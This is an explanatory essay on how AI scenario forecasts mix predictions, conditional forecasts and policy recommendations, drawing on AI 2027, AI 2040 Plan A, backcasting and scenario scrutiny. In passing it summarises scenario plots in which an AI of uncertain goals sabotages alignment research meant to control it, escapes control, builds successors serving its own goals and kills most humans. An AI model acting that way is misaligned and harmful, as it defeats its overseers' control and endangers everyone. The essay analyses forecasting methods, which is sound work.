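# Separating recommended paths from expected outcomes in AI scenario forecasts

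## What a scenario forecast claims and how a recommended path differs from an expected one

A scenario forecast is a dated, step-by-step story of the future that its authors offer as a best guess. Researchers who study advanced AI have published several since 2021. Other AI scenarios look much the same but describe a recommended path, the course of events their authors think people should bring about, however likely it is. Many documents mix the two, and readers can seldom tell from the prose alone which sentences are predictions and which are recommendations.

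### Four kinds of statement

Here is a paragraph of AI scenario prose, invented for illustration:

> In March 2029 an American company trains an AI system that does its research engineers' work better than they do. The United States and China respond with a treaty that caps the computing power either side may use in one training run. Under the cap, the next advance of the same size takes three years instead of six months. The delegations sign the treaty in a Geneva hotel ballroom with a broken air conditioner.

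Every sentence is in the present tense and none carries a probability. Their author, if asked, would defend each one differently.

The new AI system is part of the author's default forecast, which gives the probabilities of what will happen if nobody acts on the recommendation. A default forecast includes the policy responses the author expects anyway, such as a weak reporting law if the author thinks Congress would probably pass one after such a system appeared. A projection that leaves out all new policy is a no-policy baseline, and it may describe a world the author does not expect. A default forecast can be checked against events. If 2029 ends with no such system, the author was wrong, and how wrong depends on the probability stated beforehand.

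The treaty is a recommendation, and its author may put its adoption probability, the chance that the policy or something close to it takes effect, at one in twenty. A decade without a treaty would then not count against the recommendation, but evidence that the cap would do harm or that nobody could enforce it would. A reader may also reject the treaty because they want different outcomes than the author does, and no observation will settle that disagreement.

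The claim of a three-year delay is a conditional forecast, a judgement of what would follow if a stated condition were met. It can be tested directly only if the treaty's cap takes effect. Otherwise, evidence from similar limits still bears on it, such as how quickly engineers learned to get more out of restricted hardware. If an author wants the treaty because of the delay, the recommendation depends on this claim, so it deserves the hardest questioning of the four.

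The ballroom is a story choice, a detail the author picked because the narrative needed one. If the delegations sign in Vienna instead, that doesn't make the forecast wrong. But an author can misuse the label "story choice". If a different choice would have changed the plot, the detail implied a claim. A single sentence can also contain both a claim and a story choice. The author expects the new system around March, but names that month only because the story has to happen in some month.

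Three published scenarios combine these kinds in different ways. *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) is a year-by-year history of AI from 2022 to 2026. Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, tried to make this detailed trajectory as realistic as possible.

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote a scenario that continues to superhuman AI and has two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown". They call the scenario their best guess and say it is "not a recommendation or exhortation".

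*AI 2040: Plan A* (Larsen, Dean, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes an international deal that delays superintelligence (AI that is better than the best humans at every cognitive task, as well as faster and cheaper) until 2040. The paper recommends adopting the deal and predicts its effects, so those predictions are forecasts conditional on its adoption.

Both of the later works include choices made for the story. *AI 2027* calls its leading company OpenBrain, a fictional name, to avoid singling out a real firm. Its notes also say that it uses a particular kind of government contract "for the sake of concreteness", without confidence that this kind was the most likely. Dates are harder to classify. The AI Futures Project's launch post for *AI 2040* gives 2030 as the year superintelligence would have come without the deal. Yet Larsen and colleagues think AI companies will probably build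 smarter-than-human systems in the next one to ten years, and explain that a concrete scenario needs a concrete timeline. So 2030 is partly a forecast and partly a convenience, and criticism of the exact year applies to the convenience rather than the forecast.

### Probable, possible and preferable futures

Futures researchers made similar distinctions long before anyone applied them to AI. Hughes (2011), in *The Methodological Basis for Low Carbon Scenarios*, reviewed thirteen published ways of classifying scenarios and found that several use the contrast between possible and preferable futures as a main axis. Roy Amara, a former president of the Institute for the Future, proposed the best-known version in 1981, dividing the field into the study of probable, possible and preferable futures.

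How desirable a future is and how likely it is are separate questions, so a preferable future can be anything from nearly certain to barely conceivable. Its likelihood can also change, and Voros (2001), in *A primer on Futures Studies, foresight and the use of scenarios*, gives the Apollo programme as an example. In 1961 a Moon landing was President Kennedy's preferred future, but it was possible only in the sense that people could imagine it, because the knowledge to do it did not yet exist. Engineers developed that knowledge over the decade, and the landing became plausible, then probable, and happened in 1969. An estimate of how likely a recommended path is therefore needs a date, because work on the path can change its likelihood.

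In *Scenario types and techniques* (2006), Lena Börjeson and colleagues sort scenarios by whether the user wants to know what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a particular target. They call these scenarios predictive, explorative and normative, and divide each group in two. The online notes *scenario methods* list the predictive types as forecasts and what-if scenarios, the explorative types as external and strategic scenarios, and the normative types as preserving and transforming scenarios. In this scheme, a default forecast is a forecast and a conditional forecast is a what-if scenario, so both are predictive, while a recommended path is normative.

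None of the four sentences above corresponds to an explorative scenario, which claims only that its events could happen. One example is *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, a set of scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank. The scenarios, which it describes as "not predictive", are meant to help officials prepare for several plausible trajectories.

Many people in the field treat exploration as the normal use of a scenario. Hughes reports that Herman Kahn, a RAND Corporation strategist, borrowed the word "scenario" from the film industry. According to Börjeson and colleagues, Kahn was among the early developers who would have refused to apply it to predictions. Voros writes that "serious futurists are not in the business of prediction." An official with foresight training could therefore reasonably read *AI 2027* as one of a set of possibilities, although it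 was meant as something much stronger.

Van Notten and colleagues (2003), who separate descriptive scenarios from normative ones, observe that hybrids are common in practice. French government planners of the 1950s and 1960s mixed the two on purpose, in a tradition known as La Prospective. One of them, Pierre Massé, said the work was "not so much about divining the future as constructing it" (Hughes's translation). He hoped that a shared picture of a desirable end would itself move people to act. *AI 2027* rejects this use of a forecast. Its notes say that people sometimes blend prediction and recommendation in the hope of a self-fulfilling prophecy, and express the hope that its own story does not come true.

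### Backcasting

Backcasting, the most developed method for writing a recommended path, starts from a desired end state and reasons back to the present. According to *Walking together by asking questions* (Saglietti, Holmén and Holmberg, 2026), it emerged in the 1970s among scientists and planners who wanted an alternative to extrapolating trends. The energy analyst Amory Lovins practised a "backwards-looking analysis", and in *Energy backcasting* (1982) John Robinson named the method and formalised it as setting policy goals and then working out how to meet them. Robinson's *Futures under glass* (1990) proposed it for changes that take 20 to 100 years.

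Robinson's later version has six steps. The analyst determines the objectives, turns them into specific goals, constraints and targets, and describes the present system. The analyst then specifies the outside variables that the plan cannot control, works out the scenario that connects the present to the target, and analyses its impacts. The Cynefin Co's blog post *Backcasting* (2012) quotes Robinson, via a much-cited 1996 article by Karl Dreborg, on the purpose of backward reasoning. It is meant to establish whether the desired future is physically feasible and which policies would be needed to reach it, so it does not estimate how likely that future is.

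In *Back to the Future*, Damsø, Christensen and Kjær (2014) backcast from a 2050 in which Denmark's Region Zealand runs entirely on its own renewable energy. Energy demand was 96 petajoules in 2008, and they projected that it would reach 187 by 2050 if its growth went unchecked. They identified only about 129 petajoules of renewable resources with measurable potential, too little to meet that demand. Savings and efficiency measures, properly carried out, could cut 2050 demand to 75 petajoules. The resources then look sufficient, although conversion losses narrow the margin. On these figures, reaching the target requires saving energy.

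The figure of 187 petajoules is close to a no-policy baseline, and the figure of 75 is a conditional forecast. A default forecast would estimate demand given the savings the region will actually make, and would probably fall between the two. Damsø and colleagues point out that the region has no significant formal authority over energy planning, so municipalities, utilities and state agencies would have to carry out the plan. Most people who write AI policy scenarios also lack such authority and depend on others to act on their recommendations.

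Backcasting works less well for AI than for its usual subjects. The Cynefin Co notes that these are subjects like energy, where engineers can settle whether each step is feasible even if the politics stay uncertain. Engineers can add up petajoules, but nobody can yet calculate how much a cap on training runs would slow AI progress, so the conditional forecasts in an AI plan depend much more on judgement.

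According to Kok and colleagues (2011), explorative scenarios and backcasts differ mainly in vantage point and in whether they include norms. Vantage point also separates backcasts from scenario forecasts. "Most stories are written backwards," Kokotajlo complained in 2021, meaning that authors choose an ending and arrange events to reach it, whereas real events unfold forwards. He therefore wrote *What 2026 looks like* forwards, beginning with 2022, then assuming it had happened and asking what 2023 would bring.

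*AI 2027* has two endings, one of which is structured somewhat like a backcast. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending without aiming at any particular outcome, then added the slowdown ending because they wanted to show a more hopeful outcome. They say the slowdown ending was harder to write because they had to get from a bad situation to a good result. They do not recommend the path it describes, so a reader cannot infer a recommendation from a happy ending.

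New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet tells officials to identify the range of potential futures separately before they backcast (work backwards from a desired future). Otherwise, the desired future tends to become a simple projection of today.

### Why the likeliest story is still improbable

A story needs dates, and an honest forecaster's view of a date is a spread of probabilities. Suppose a forecaster in 2025 gave these chances for the arrival of some AI milestone (the numbers are invented):

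| Year of arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 18% | 26% |
| 2028 | 13% | 39% |
| 2029 | 9% | 48% |
| 2030 | 7% | 55% |
| 2031–2035 | 20% (4% a year) | 75% |
| Later, thinly spread, or never | 25% | 100% |

The mode, the single most likely year, is 2027. The median is 2030, the year in which the cumulative probability passes 50%. The median is later than the mode because the distribution is skewed, as the milestone could arrive very late but not before the forecast date. A forecaster who sets a story in 2027 has picked the most likely year but still thinks there is a 74% chance that the milestone comes later or never.

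*AI 2027* is named for the year that was roughly its authors' mode for the arrival of artificial general intelligence, but their individual medians ranged from 2028 to 2035, according to its notes. They first explained this difference in a footnote, then moved the explanation into the opening text in November 2025 to prevent misunderstandings.

A median requires values that can be put in order, as dates and sums of money can, but whole histories can't be ranked from low to high. A copy of the 2021 story is nonetheless titled *What 2026 looks like (Daniel's median future)*. The standard Kokotajlo set in the text is closer to a mode: he knew of no other trajectory of similar detail that was clearly more plausible.

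Even a story that meets this standard is very unlikely to come true as a whole. Its probability is a product:

P(story) = P(first event) × P(second event, given the first) × P(third event, given the first two) × …

No factor can exceed 1, so each uncertain detail lowers the scenario's probability, and the scenario can never be more likely than its least likely detail. CFG built its scenarios from nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI agents speed up AI research at least threefold and whether at least 20 countries and regions sign a binding safety agreement. Nine such questions allow 2⁹ = 512 combinations. Suppose a forecaster is 80% sure of each answer and the answers are independent. The most likely combination is the one in which all nine favoured answers are right, and its probability is 0.8⁹, or about 13%. Changing any one answer gives a different scenario with a probability of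 about 3.4%. There are nine such scenarios, with a combined probability of about 30%, so the forecaster should consider exactly one wrong answer more than twice as likely as none.

Real events are rarely independent. A treaty is more likely after a frightening accident, for example, and a well-made story is more probable when each event raises the chance of the next. But a detailed story is still unlikely to come true in full. If it has a hundred details, each 95% likely given everything before it, the probability that all of them happen is about 0.6%.

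Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 that he fully expected the world to diverge quickly from his story, and in places it did. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, praises his foresight but notes that he dated some events too late. The United States restricted chip exports to China and AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in late 2022, but his story placed these events in mid-2024 and 2025 respectively. Kokotajlo wrote that anyone who wanted to hold such divergences against his judgement should produce their own story, written in 2021, that was equally detailed and more accurate. That is a fair way to compare stories, but a policymaker usually needs the probability of a broader claim that many different stories would satisfy, such as the arrival of a certain kind of system before 2030.

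The same arithmetic applies to a recommended path. In the invented paragraph, the chance of that exact treaty, signed in that ballroom after that company's breakthrough, is close to zero under any assumptions. The adoption probability could be a hundred times higher, because it covers every cap that would have roughly the same effect, wherever the delegations sign it.

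## Deciding whether to present a policy proposal as a story

An author needs a good reason to write a detailed recommended path that will almost certainly not happen as written. *AI 2040*, for example, took most of its team's time for about a year, while a policy paper could have listed the same recommendations in a few pages.

People who defend the format say that writing a proposal as a story forces the author to make choices that an abstract proposal leaves open, and exposes contradictions and side effects. They also say that a story gives critics something definite to attack, helps readers picture an outcome they otherwise couldn't, and reaches more people. The first two benefits help the author even if nobody else reads the story. The other benefits and most of the risks depend on publication, so deciding to write a story is separate from deciding to publish it.

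### How scenario scrutiny works

The argument for presenting a policy proposal as a story is that writing the story tests the proposal. In this method, called scenario scrutiny, the writer tells a detailed, plausible story in which someone carries out the proposal, and looks for where the proposal fails. The AI Futures Project, which produced both *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*, explained the method in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025) while it was still drafting *AI 2040*.

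The author starts from a default picture of the next few years, inserts the policy at the point where it would take effect, and works out what happens next, step by step. At each step, the author checks whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given what the others are doing and the limits it faces. If a government keeps a treaty that it would gain by breaking, the author has to explain why or change the story. The author then asks what-if questions, such as whether the policy would still work if China had time to build its own chip supply chain. Whenever the policy fails or the story becomes implausible, the author revises the policy or the plot and continues from there.

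One of the group's own examples is a law that makes AI developers strictly liable, so they pay for harm their systems cause even if they were careful. The default scenario comes from *AI 2027*, in which OpenBrain, the leading American company, uses a system named Agent-4 internally to speed up AI research fiftyfold. OpenBrain doesn't know whether Agent-4 has the goals its makers intended. A Chinese competitor, DeepCent, is two months behind.

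If OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, it may lose control of it. If it shuts Agent-4 down, its research slows and DeepCent takes the lead. Suppose Congress passed the liability law in 2026. OpenBrain still faces much the same choice. The law may have prevented some risky public releases, but OpenBrain has not released Agent-4 to the public. A future lawsuit is a weak deterrent for a company that fears losing the race this year, and if Agent-4 escapes control, there may be no court left to hear the case.

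A supporter of the law could answer that the main danger is criminals misusing AI, in which case courts would survive to make companies pay, or that liability was always just one part of a larger package. The AI Futures Project accepts both answers, but for the second it asks the supporter to find a scenario in which the law does change the outcome, then consider how likely that scenario is and how much they had to change their default expectations to reach it. The exercise shows only that liability law fails to solve the problem in a world with a two-month race and an AI of unknown loyalty, so anyone who finds that world implausible can reject the finding too.

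Other proposals fail earlier, because their authors have not made the choices a plot requires. Someone who calls for democratic, multinational development of AI may find, when they try to write the first scene, that they have no particular institution in mind. The goal "beat China" doesn't specify what happens afterward. The essayist Gwern, whom the group quotes, asks what the United States would do with a one-year lead: sabotage Chinese projects, sell China a licence, or simply enjoy the economic growth. A proposal to retrain displaced workers has a similar gap. In a story where AI does all office work, the author must say which jobs those workers move into and how long automated researchers take to build robots that can do those jobs too.

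A reader objected to the equilibrium question, citing Donald Trump's tariffs and chip export policies as moves that followed no national interest. Kokotajlo replied in the comments on the AI Futures Project post that the question is a sanity check, not a description of the world. A plan may rely on a president acting irrationally, as long as its author argues that the president probably will.

Another commenter objected that every scenario contains unstated assumptions about who has the authority to pause a project or overrule somebody else. This is a serious problem for *AI 2040*. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of its text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that America is wise "by narrative fiat" while its rivals have to behave believably. *AI 2040* therefore tests China's motives for signing a deal but not America's. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility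 for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan's president rapidly compels private laboratories to comply and binds the country to a decade-long regime, although Congress controls spending, courts hear property claims, and treaties need the Senate's consent. Anyone who recommends a policy has to assume that somebody adopts it, but adoption by the United States would consist of many separate decisions by people with their own incentives, and a story can test those decisions too.

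### What the method changed in Plan A

The best-documented change concerns verification, the technology that would let each country check that the other is keeping a deal. In an early version, the United States and China agreed to pause before either had a superhuman coder, an AI that outperforms the best human programmers. The authors then noticed that a robust agreement would be much harder without verification technology, much of which did not exist yet. So they added an "Operation Warp Speed for Verification" earlier in the story, named after the American crash programme for Covid-19 vaccines. The AI Futures Project reports that this also changed its priorities for policy today. A policy paper could easily have recommended an early pause and strict verification in separate chapters without anyone noticing that work on verification had to start first.

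The evidence about dropped ideas is weaker. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026), the team writes that it often drafted an idea it liked, found that it conflicted with another part of the vision, and had to choose between the two. The team doesn't name any of these ideas, so readers cannot tell whether it gave up major policies or small details.

About a year of scenario scrutiny left some problems in the published story. In it, the United States passes only minor AI laws before it makes a deal with China. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that he might regret this, because China is more likely to agree once America has a good version of the rules at home. He linked this to a critique by the researcher Richard Ngo. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise an interview from less than three weeks after publication in which Kokotajlo already held that the United States should regulate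 first and then invite China to match it.

### What readers gain from a published story

One comment on the launch post for *AI 2040* is good evidence for publishing a policy proposal as a story, since critics need a sequence of events before they can say the sequence is wrong. The commenter answered the plan for slowing algorithmic research with a counter-story, in which an Indian company publishes a vague paper about a new training dataset and a lenient regulator approves it. The company's model then seems slightly smarter than it should be. The American regulator has 200 staff, 50 of whom joined because an ocean computing cluster was harming fish, and it is already busy with complaints about other models. By the time it makes any progress with India, European and American companies have probably copied the technique.

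The commenter concludes that such a system could slow progress by at most a factor of two, and that governments would do better to control chips and factories, which are physical objects. The objection concerns an important part of the plan. According to another commenter, co-author Romeo Dean has conceded that most of the slowdown in algorithms must come from regulators, because openness about research will not be enough.

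Specific criticism can also improve a plan. Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, objected that Plan A accumulates "dry tinder", computing power that regulators keep away from dangerous research but that governments or companies could quickly redirect if the deal collapsed. Larsen argued in *Plan A* (2026), a post suggesting further work, that someone could write a version that meets this concern by limiting computing power instead of algorithms. Kokotajlo similarly told a critic who disliked the loose international governance in *AI 2040* that the team would gladly adopt a better structure if someone proposed one.

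Critics of a story often have to infer its claims, and they may infer them wrongly or attack a detail that matters little to the proposal. The AI researcher Kyle Corbitt, quoted by the blogger Zvi in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, doubts that Canadian voters would let China build thousands of data centres in their country. Those data centres are part of the plan's fail-safe. If the deal broke down, each side could destroy the computing power built under it, and America could easily seize Chinese data centres in Canada. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that this was a "very dumb" mechanism for people who distrust electronic kill switches, and that Plan A could proceed, at greater risk, without any such fail-safe. Canadian voters could therefore reject the data centres without defeating the plan.

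A story can also help people picture an outcome. Alexander argues that most people can't visualise AI going well, and that regulators need to know what they are aiming for. He reports that Kokotajlo wants Plan A to serve as a minimum standard, so that when a politician proposes a data centre ban or a retraining programme, voters ask whether it would lead to an outcome at least as good.

However, readers can picture this future partly because the authors chose the parts that are easiest to picture. Astral Codex Ten also reports that they set an intelligence explosion in 2040, soon after governments hand some of their powers to AIs, "just for narrative flow", and that they moved material about dividing up galaxies out of the main text because they feared it would put off Washington policymakers. *Plan A by AI 2040* expects the narrative to err, as most science fiction does, towards a world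 that people can understand and relate to. It is also unfair to judge a retraining bill against this story, because the bill's sponsor has not written a story in which the bill succeeds.

The evidence on reach is mixed. Rodriguez and Cox say that millions of people, including Vice President Vance, read *AI 2027*. That is far more than most policy papers can expect, but it is only one example, and *AI 2027* was an alarming forecast rather than a recommendation. Zvi expects that most people who encounter Plan A will never read it and will reduce it to a few sentences, such as "slow down AI" and "make a deal with China", which would fit in the summary of an ordinary paper. A commenter in the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* suspects that much of the scenario is too strange to persuade politicians. Kokotajlo ranks reaching powerful groups third among his priorities, after being correct and explaining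 ideas clearly to a wide audience. For a forecaster whose readers are policymakers, reach is probably the weakest of these reasons.

### Krier's case against the format

Séb Krier, a former UK government adviser who now works at an AI company, published nine objections to Plan A, and the first was to scenario writing itself. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes him as saying that scenarios "fix some assumptions in time", so readers have to reason within the framework and paths on offer. He adds that it isn't very hard to design a scenario that implicitly favours a particular outcome, and that the level of detail can create a false sense of coherence. He also complains that scenarios blur description, prediction and recommendation, a separate problem that better labelling could reduce.

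Two reactions in Zvi's collection illustrate the point about fixed assumptions. Andy Masley, an early reviewer, had no firm view on whether AI progress would be extremely rapid or whether AIs could replace most human workers. Granting those assumptions, he was surprised by how hard it was to find holes in the conclusions. The journalist Timothy B. Lee rejected the premises and found the whole scenario so implausible that he was not sure where to start. Masley's reaction is a compliment to the authors' care, but it also supports Krier, because a careful reader who accepts the story's framework may find little to object to without testing the assumptions that Masley granted and Lee rejected.

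Plan A defends its level of detail by comparing itself to the Normandy invasion, whose planners knew that events would quickly diverge from their plans but could not have coordinated such an effort without them. This is a reasonable defence of detailed planning, and it answers anyone who reads Plan A as a timetable. It doesn't address Krier's complaint, which was about how a story affects readers' thinking when it has already settled the pace of AI progress and the strength of the economy.

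Krier said that it is easy to write a story that favours an outcome. The authors reply that it is "actually very difficult to design a coherent scenario" that does so, and cite the good ideas they had to give up. Both can be true, because Krier did not say that the story had to be coherent. The authors' experience shows that the format constrains an honest author, and that *AI 2040* took more than wishful thinking.

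Even when a coherent story is hard to write, producing one is only weak evidence that the plan would work. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader gives a plan a 20% chance of being workable, and that authors can write a coherent story for 90% of workable plans and 60% of unworkable ones. If the authors try once and fail, the reader should lower the estimate to about 6%. If they succeed, the reader should raise it only to about 27%. If they can try up to three times, with each attempt independent of the last, they will find a coherent story for about 94% of unworkable plans, and success should raise the estimate only from 20% to about 21%.

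The AI Futures Project agrees that failing to write a plausible story is a big red flag but that succeeding isn't enough, just as a builder doesn't win a contract merely by submitting a blueprint. A record of the failed attempts would make success more informative, but the reply to Krier doesn't include one.

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote their earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, without a planned outcome. They wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and did it again. This gave them some protection against steering the story towards an ending they wanted. Writers who recommend a path know roughly where it has to end. They can still write in chronological order and let rivals act on their own incentives, but they have a reason to keep revising until the ending is good.

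The AI Futures Project had already described a version of false coherence in 2025. An author can write a concrete story, gloss over the confusing parts and come away more confident than before. The project says that some of this is probably unavoidable and that outside reviewers can help. It also warns that people tend to rate easily imagined events as more likely, and that anchoring on a single scenario, or building all later estimates on it, is perhaps the biggest risk of writing one. Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) likewise finds that planners are more likely to anchor when they work from a single scenario.

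### What other formats make easy to check

The last defence of scenarios is that they are the worst way to make AI policy recommendations "except for all the other ways", because the other ways let writers avoid making real claims about the future. Policy papers often do allow this, but other formats expose different claims to criticism.

| Format | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Policy paper | Whether each measure is legal, affordable and backed by evidence | Whether the measures work together, and in what order |
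| One detailed story | Whether the steps fit together and each actor has a motive | How likely the steps are, and whether the plan survives other assumptions |
| Several short scenarios | Whether a policy holds up in different futures | Whether any one future makes sense in detail |
| Table of conditional forecasts | How much difference the author expects the policy to make | Why it would make that difference |
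| Tabletop exercise | Whether people playing rivals find a way around the plan | Whether other players would have acted the same way |

Writing several short scenarios is the most direct way to address Krier's worry about fixed assumptions. Scenario scrutiny examines one plan in depth, whereas scenario planning, as *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* describes it, evaluates strategies across several plausible futures. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK's Government Office for Science, combines six uncertainties into five contrasting futures. It assumes no UK government intervention in any of them, so officials can add their own policy and see where it fails. The Centre for Future Generations scenarios, which range from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion, allow the same kind of test.

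A table of conditional forecasts can include probabilities that a story has to leave out. An author might write that the chance of a serious AI accident by 2035 is 30% without a licensing law and 20% with one (again, invented numbers), and readers can dispute either figure. Such figures would be awkward in a narrative, as the AI Futures Project illustrates with a sentence beginning "Then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI". A table also makes bolder claims about the future than most stories do, so the team's defence fails against this format. But a table can look more exact than it is. When the forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute ran a workshop on AI risk and policy, only five or six people on average forecast each question, and the organizers warned that the results had "low to moderate resilience".

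Tabletop exercises are the best test of incentives, because each player pursues the goals of an assigned role and nobody has to follow the author's plot. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that war-gaming scrutinizes a plan more closely than writing a scenario does, since somebody's job is to break the plan. He gave the example of a Japanese war game for the Battle of Midway in 1942, in which the officer playing the Americans placed a fleet to the north and wrecked the Japanese force. The planners dismissed the result because they believed the Americans did not know about the coming attack. The Americans did know, and they won the battle in much the same way.

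Authors can combine these formats. The Centre for Future Generations recommends that governments pair scenario exercises with specific, quantified projections, and *AI 2040* drew on tabletop exercises and came with more than a dozen supplements. Larsen would like to build a large set of competing scenarios, including an indefinite halt to AI progress and variants of Plan A with different assumptions. Comparisons between scenarios are fairer when each gets equal treatment. The alternatives to Plan A in *AI 2040* are shorter stories, and their writer said in the comments that they received less detail and ended ambiguously, so a reader who compares them with Plan A is partly comparing how much work went into each.

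### When a story is worth its cost

An author can start with a one-page story, which the AI Futures Project considers better than nothing. For a narrow measure, such as a rule requiring companies to report AI accidents, a page is usually enough to show who would evade it and how.

A longer story is worth writing when the order of events matters because the proposal depends on several actors responding to one another over years, and when the author is still free to change the proposal. A team that has already promised its funders or a minister a particular plan will be tempted to change the plot rather than the plan. The author should keep a list of what each draft changed and have someone who dislikes the plan play its opponents. The author should also retell the story briefly with the most disputed assumption reversed, for example with AI progress taking three times as long. If the recommendation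 makes sense only in the original version, it should include that assumption as a condition.

A story should be published only if it shows readers something a summary could not, such as how a deal between two distrustful governments would work from year to year. The author also needs time to publish a short list of recommendations and a table of probabilities beside it. If there is time for only one or the other, a policymaker will usually get more from the list and table, and the author can keep the story as a working draft.

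## Stating what is expected to happen by default

A table of probabilities for policymakers should begin with the default forecast, which the author should write down and date before drafting any of the recommended path. An author who writes the story first will be tempted to keep its dates when the numbers change, because a story takes months to rewrite, whereas a number can be changed in minutes. An author recommending a plan will also be tempted to make the world without it look bad. A dated forecast lets readers check whether the default became gloomier while the author was working on the plan.

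Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) took a similar precaution with their model of AI progress. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they say they tried not to look at the model's results while choosing its inputs, in case they were subconsciously biased towards confirming what they already believed.

### Three meanings of "by default"

"By default" can mean that governments adopt no new policy, that they continue their current policy, or that they do whatever the author expects. These assumptions can lead to quite different forecasts.

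Suppose a country limits the electricity that new AI data centres may draw, under a law that expires at the end of 2028. A minister asks a forecaster how likely it is that, by the end of 2032, some company there will have an AI that can replace its whole research staff. (All the numbers are invented.)

With no new policy, the law expires, nothing replaces it, and the forecaster's answer is 70%. If current policy continues, parliament keeps renewing the limit, and the answer is 60%. The forecaster doesn't fully expect either. They see a 10% chance that the law lapses, a 50% chance that parliament renews it and does nothing else, and a 40% chance that parliament renews it and also passes a weak licensing law, which would bring the answer down to 35%. The forecast that includes expected policy is the weighted average:

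0.10 × 70% + 0.50 × 60% + 0.40 × 35% = 51%

The forecaster wants to recommend a much stricter licensing law, under which the chance would be 25%. How much this law seems to help depends on what "default" means.

| What "by default" assumes | Chance of such an AI by the end of 2032 | Apparent effect of the strict law |
|---|---|---|
| No new policy | 70% | 45 percentage points |
| Current policy continued | 60% | 35 percentage points |
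| The policy the forecaster expects | 51% | 26 percentage points |

An author can fail to notice which meaning they are using. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues admitted that they had not been clear whether they were forecasting when AI milestones would actually arrive or when they would arrive if nobody slowed AI down. Their supplementary materials implied that they had allowed for non-technical slowdowns, but they hadn't thought much about these, and some of them had explicitly assumed there would be none. They decided to make their future forecasts conditional on AI progress going as fast as is technically feasible. Taken literally, that condition describes a faster world than a no-policy baseline, because it also rules out companies choosing to slow down.

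They consider this more informative than accounting for the likelihood of various levels of slowdown. That may well be true for other AI researchers, since this approach separates a technical question from a political one. But a minister who asks when something will happen wants an answer that includes the politics.

The main figure for policymakers should therefore include the policy responses the author expects. Of the three figures, only this one describes what the author thinks will happen, and it avoids crediting the recommendation with benefits that a weaker law would probably have brought anyway. The no-policy figure is still worth printing underneath, with the no-policy assumption stated in the same sentence.

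There are two good objections to this choice. First, an expert on AI may be a poor judge of parliaments. But if the expert leaves politics out, the minister is left to adjust for it alone, usually without realising that an adjustment is needed. Second, the forecast becomes circular when its readers are the people whose behaviour it predicts. A minister who sees 51% instead of 70% may relax, although the lower figure depends partly on ministers not relaxing. Publishing the parts of the calculation as well as the total addresses both objections. A reader who thinks the weak licensing law has a 10% chance, not 40%, can then work out a new figure.

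### How *AI 2027* came to have two endings

Kokotajlo and colleagues intended *AI 2027* as a forecast, but many readers misunderstood when its authors expected the events to happen. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview published in August 2026 but recorded months earlier, co-author Eli Lifland recalls writing a first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo. Thomas Larsen joined about six months later, Romeo Dean worked part-time on the computing and security forecasts, and Scott Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that they kept asking "what would happen next". They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people.

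A scenario that takes the most likely option at each step can be less realistic than one that includes a surprise, even though any particular surprise is improbable. Lifland gives the example of a very strange event with a 3% chance of happening in any given month. A writer who always picks the most likely option will leave it out every month, yet the chance of at least one such event in the 33 months from the scenario's publication to the end of 2027 is 1 − 0.97³³, or about 63%. The team tried to allow for this, but Lifland thinks it probably didn't go far enough.

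AI 2027 was meant to depict what its authors considered most likely on the points they thought most important, such as whether the AI would turn out to have the wrong goals and how far governments would get involved. They were less confident about the finer details. Lifland, one of the authors, recalls giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals the AI has in the story.

The two endings split late in 2027. OpenBrain has found signs that its AI is sabotaging research meant to keep it under control. Someone has leaked the evidence to the *New York Times*, and China is only a few months behind. A committee of company and government officials votes on whether to slow down. In the race ending, development continues, the AI designs successors that serve its own goals, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the slowdown ending, the company switches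 to a safer way of building AI, which works even though the company has only a few months' lead in which to check it.

A forecast would normally have one ending, and Lifland gave AXRP several reasons for adding a second. He and his coauthors wanted to show which decisions would separate success from failure, and they worried that a single ending would make them seem more confident than they were. They also learned from trying to write it. For a while they looked for an ending that would turn out well even if two or three months were too short to make the AI safe, but they could not find one with believable geopolitics. The published slowdown ending therefore depends on luck, as Lifland agreed when the interviewer, Daniel Filan, suggested it.

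Filan also said twice that the authors thought the race ending was more likely. Lifland did not dispute this or give a probability for either ending. *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025) praises the scenario but calls the race ending its only realistic path and says the slowdown relies on "wildly optimistic miracles". A researcher wrote the essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI.

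Even if readers had been given a probability for the race ending, they could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion, because that ending combines two claims, that an AI with the wrong goals takes control and that it then kills everyone. Lifland puts the chance of extinction given such a takeover at less than 50%, and says many of his co-authors were close to 50% when they wrote the scenario. If an author gave the takeover a 60% chance (an invented figure) and extinction after a takeover 50%, the chance of extinction by this route would be 30%. That author could believe the race ending was the likelier of the two endings and still expect humanity to survive.

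The foreword to *AI 2027* gives the scenario's goal as "predictive accuracy", and a reminder in the slowdown ending says that the authors do not endorse many of the actions in either branch. Some readers still treated the slowdown as a target. One commenter suggested publicising the scenario so that politicians would press for the slowdown timeline. Another, who had read the reminder, asked for a second good ending based on actions the authors did recommend.

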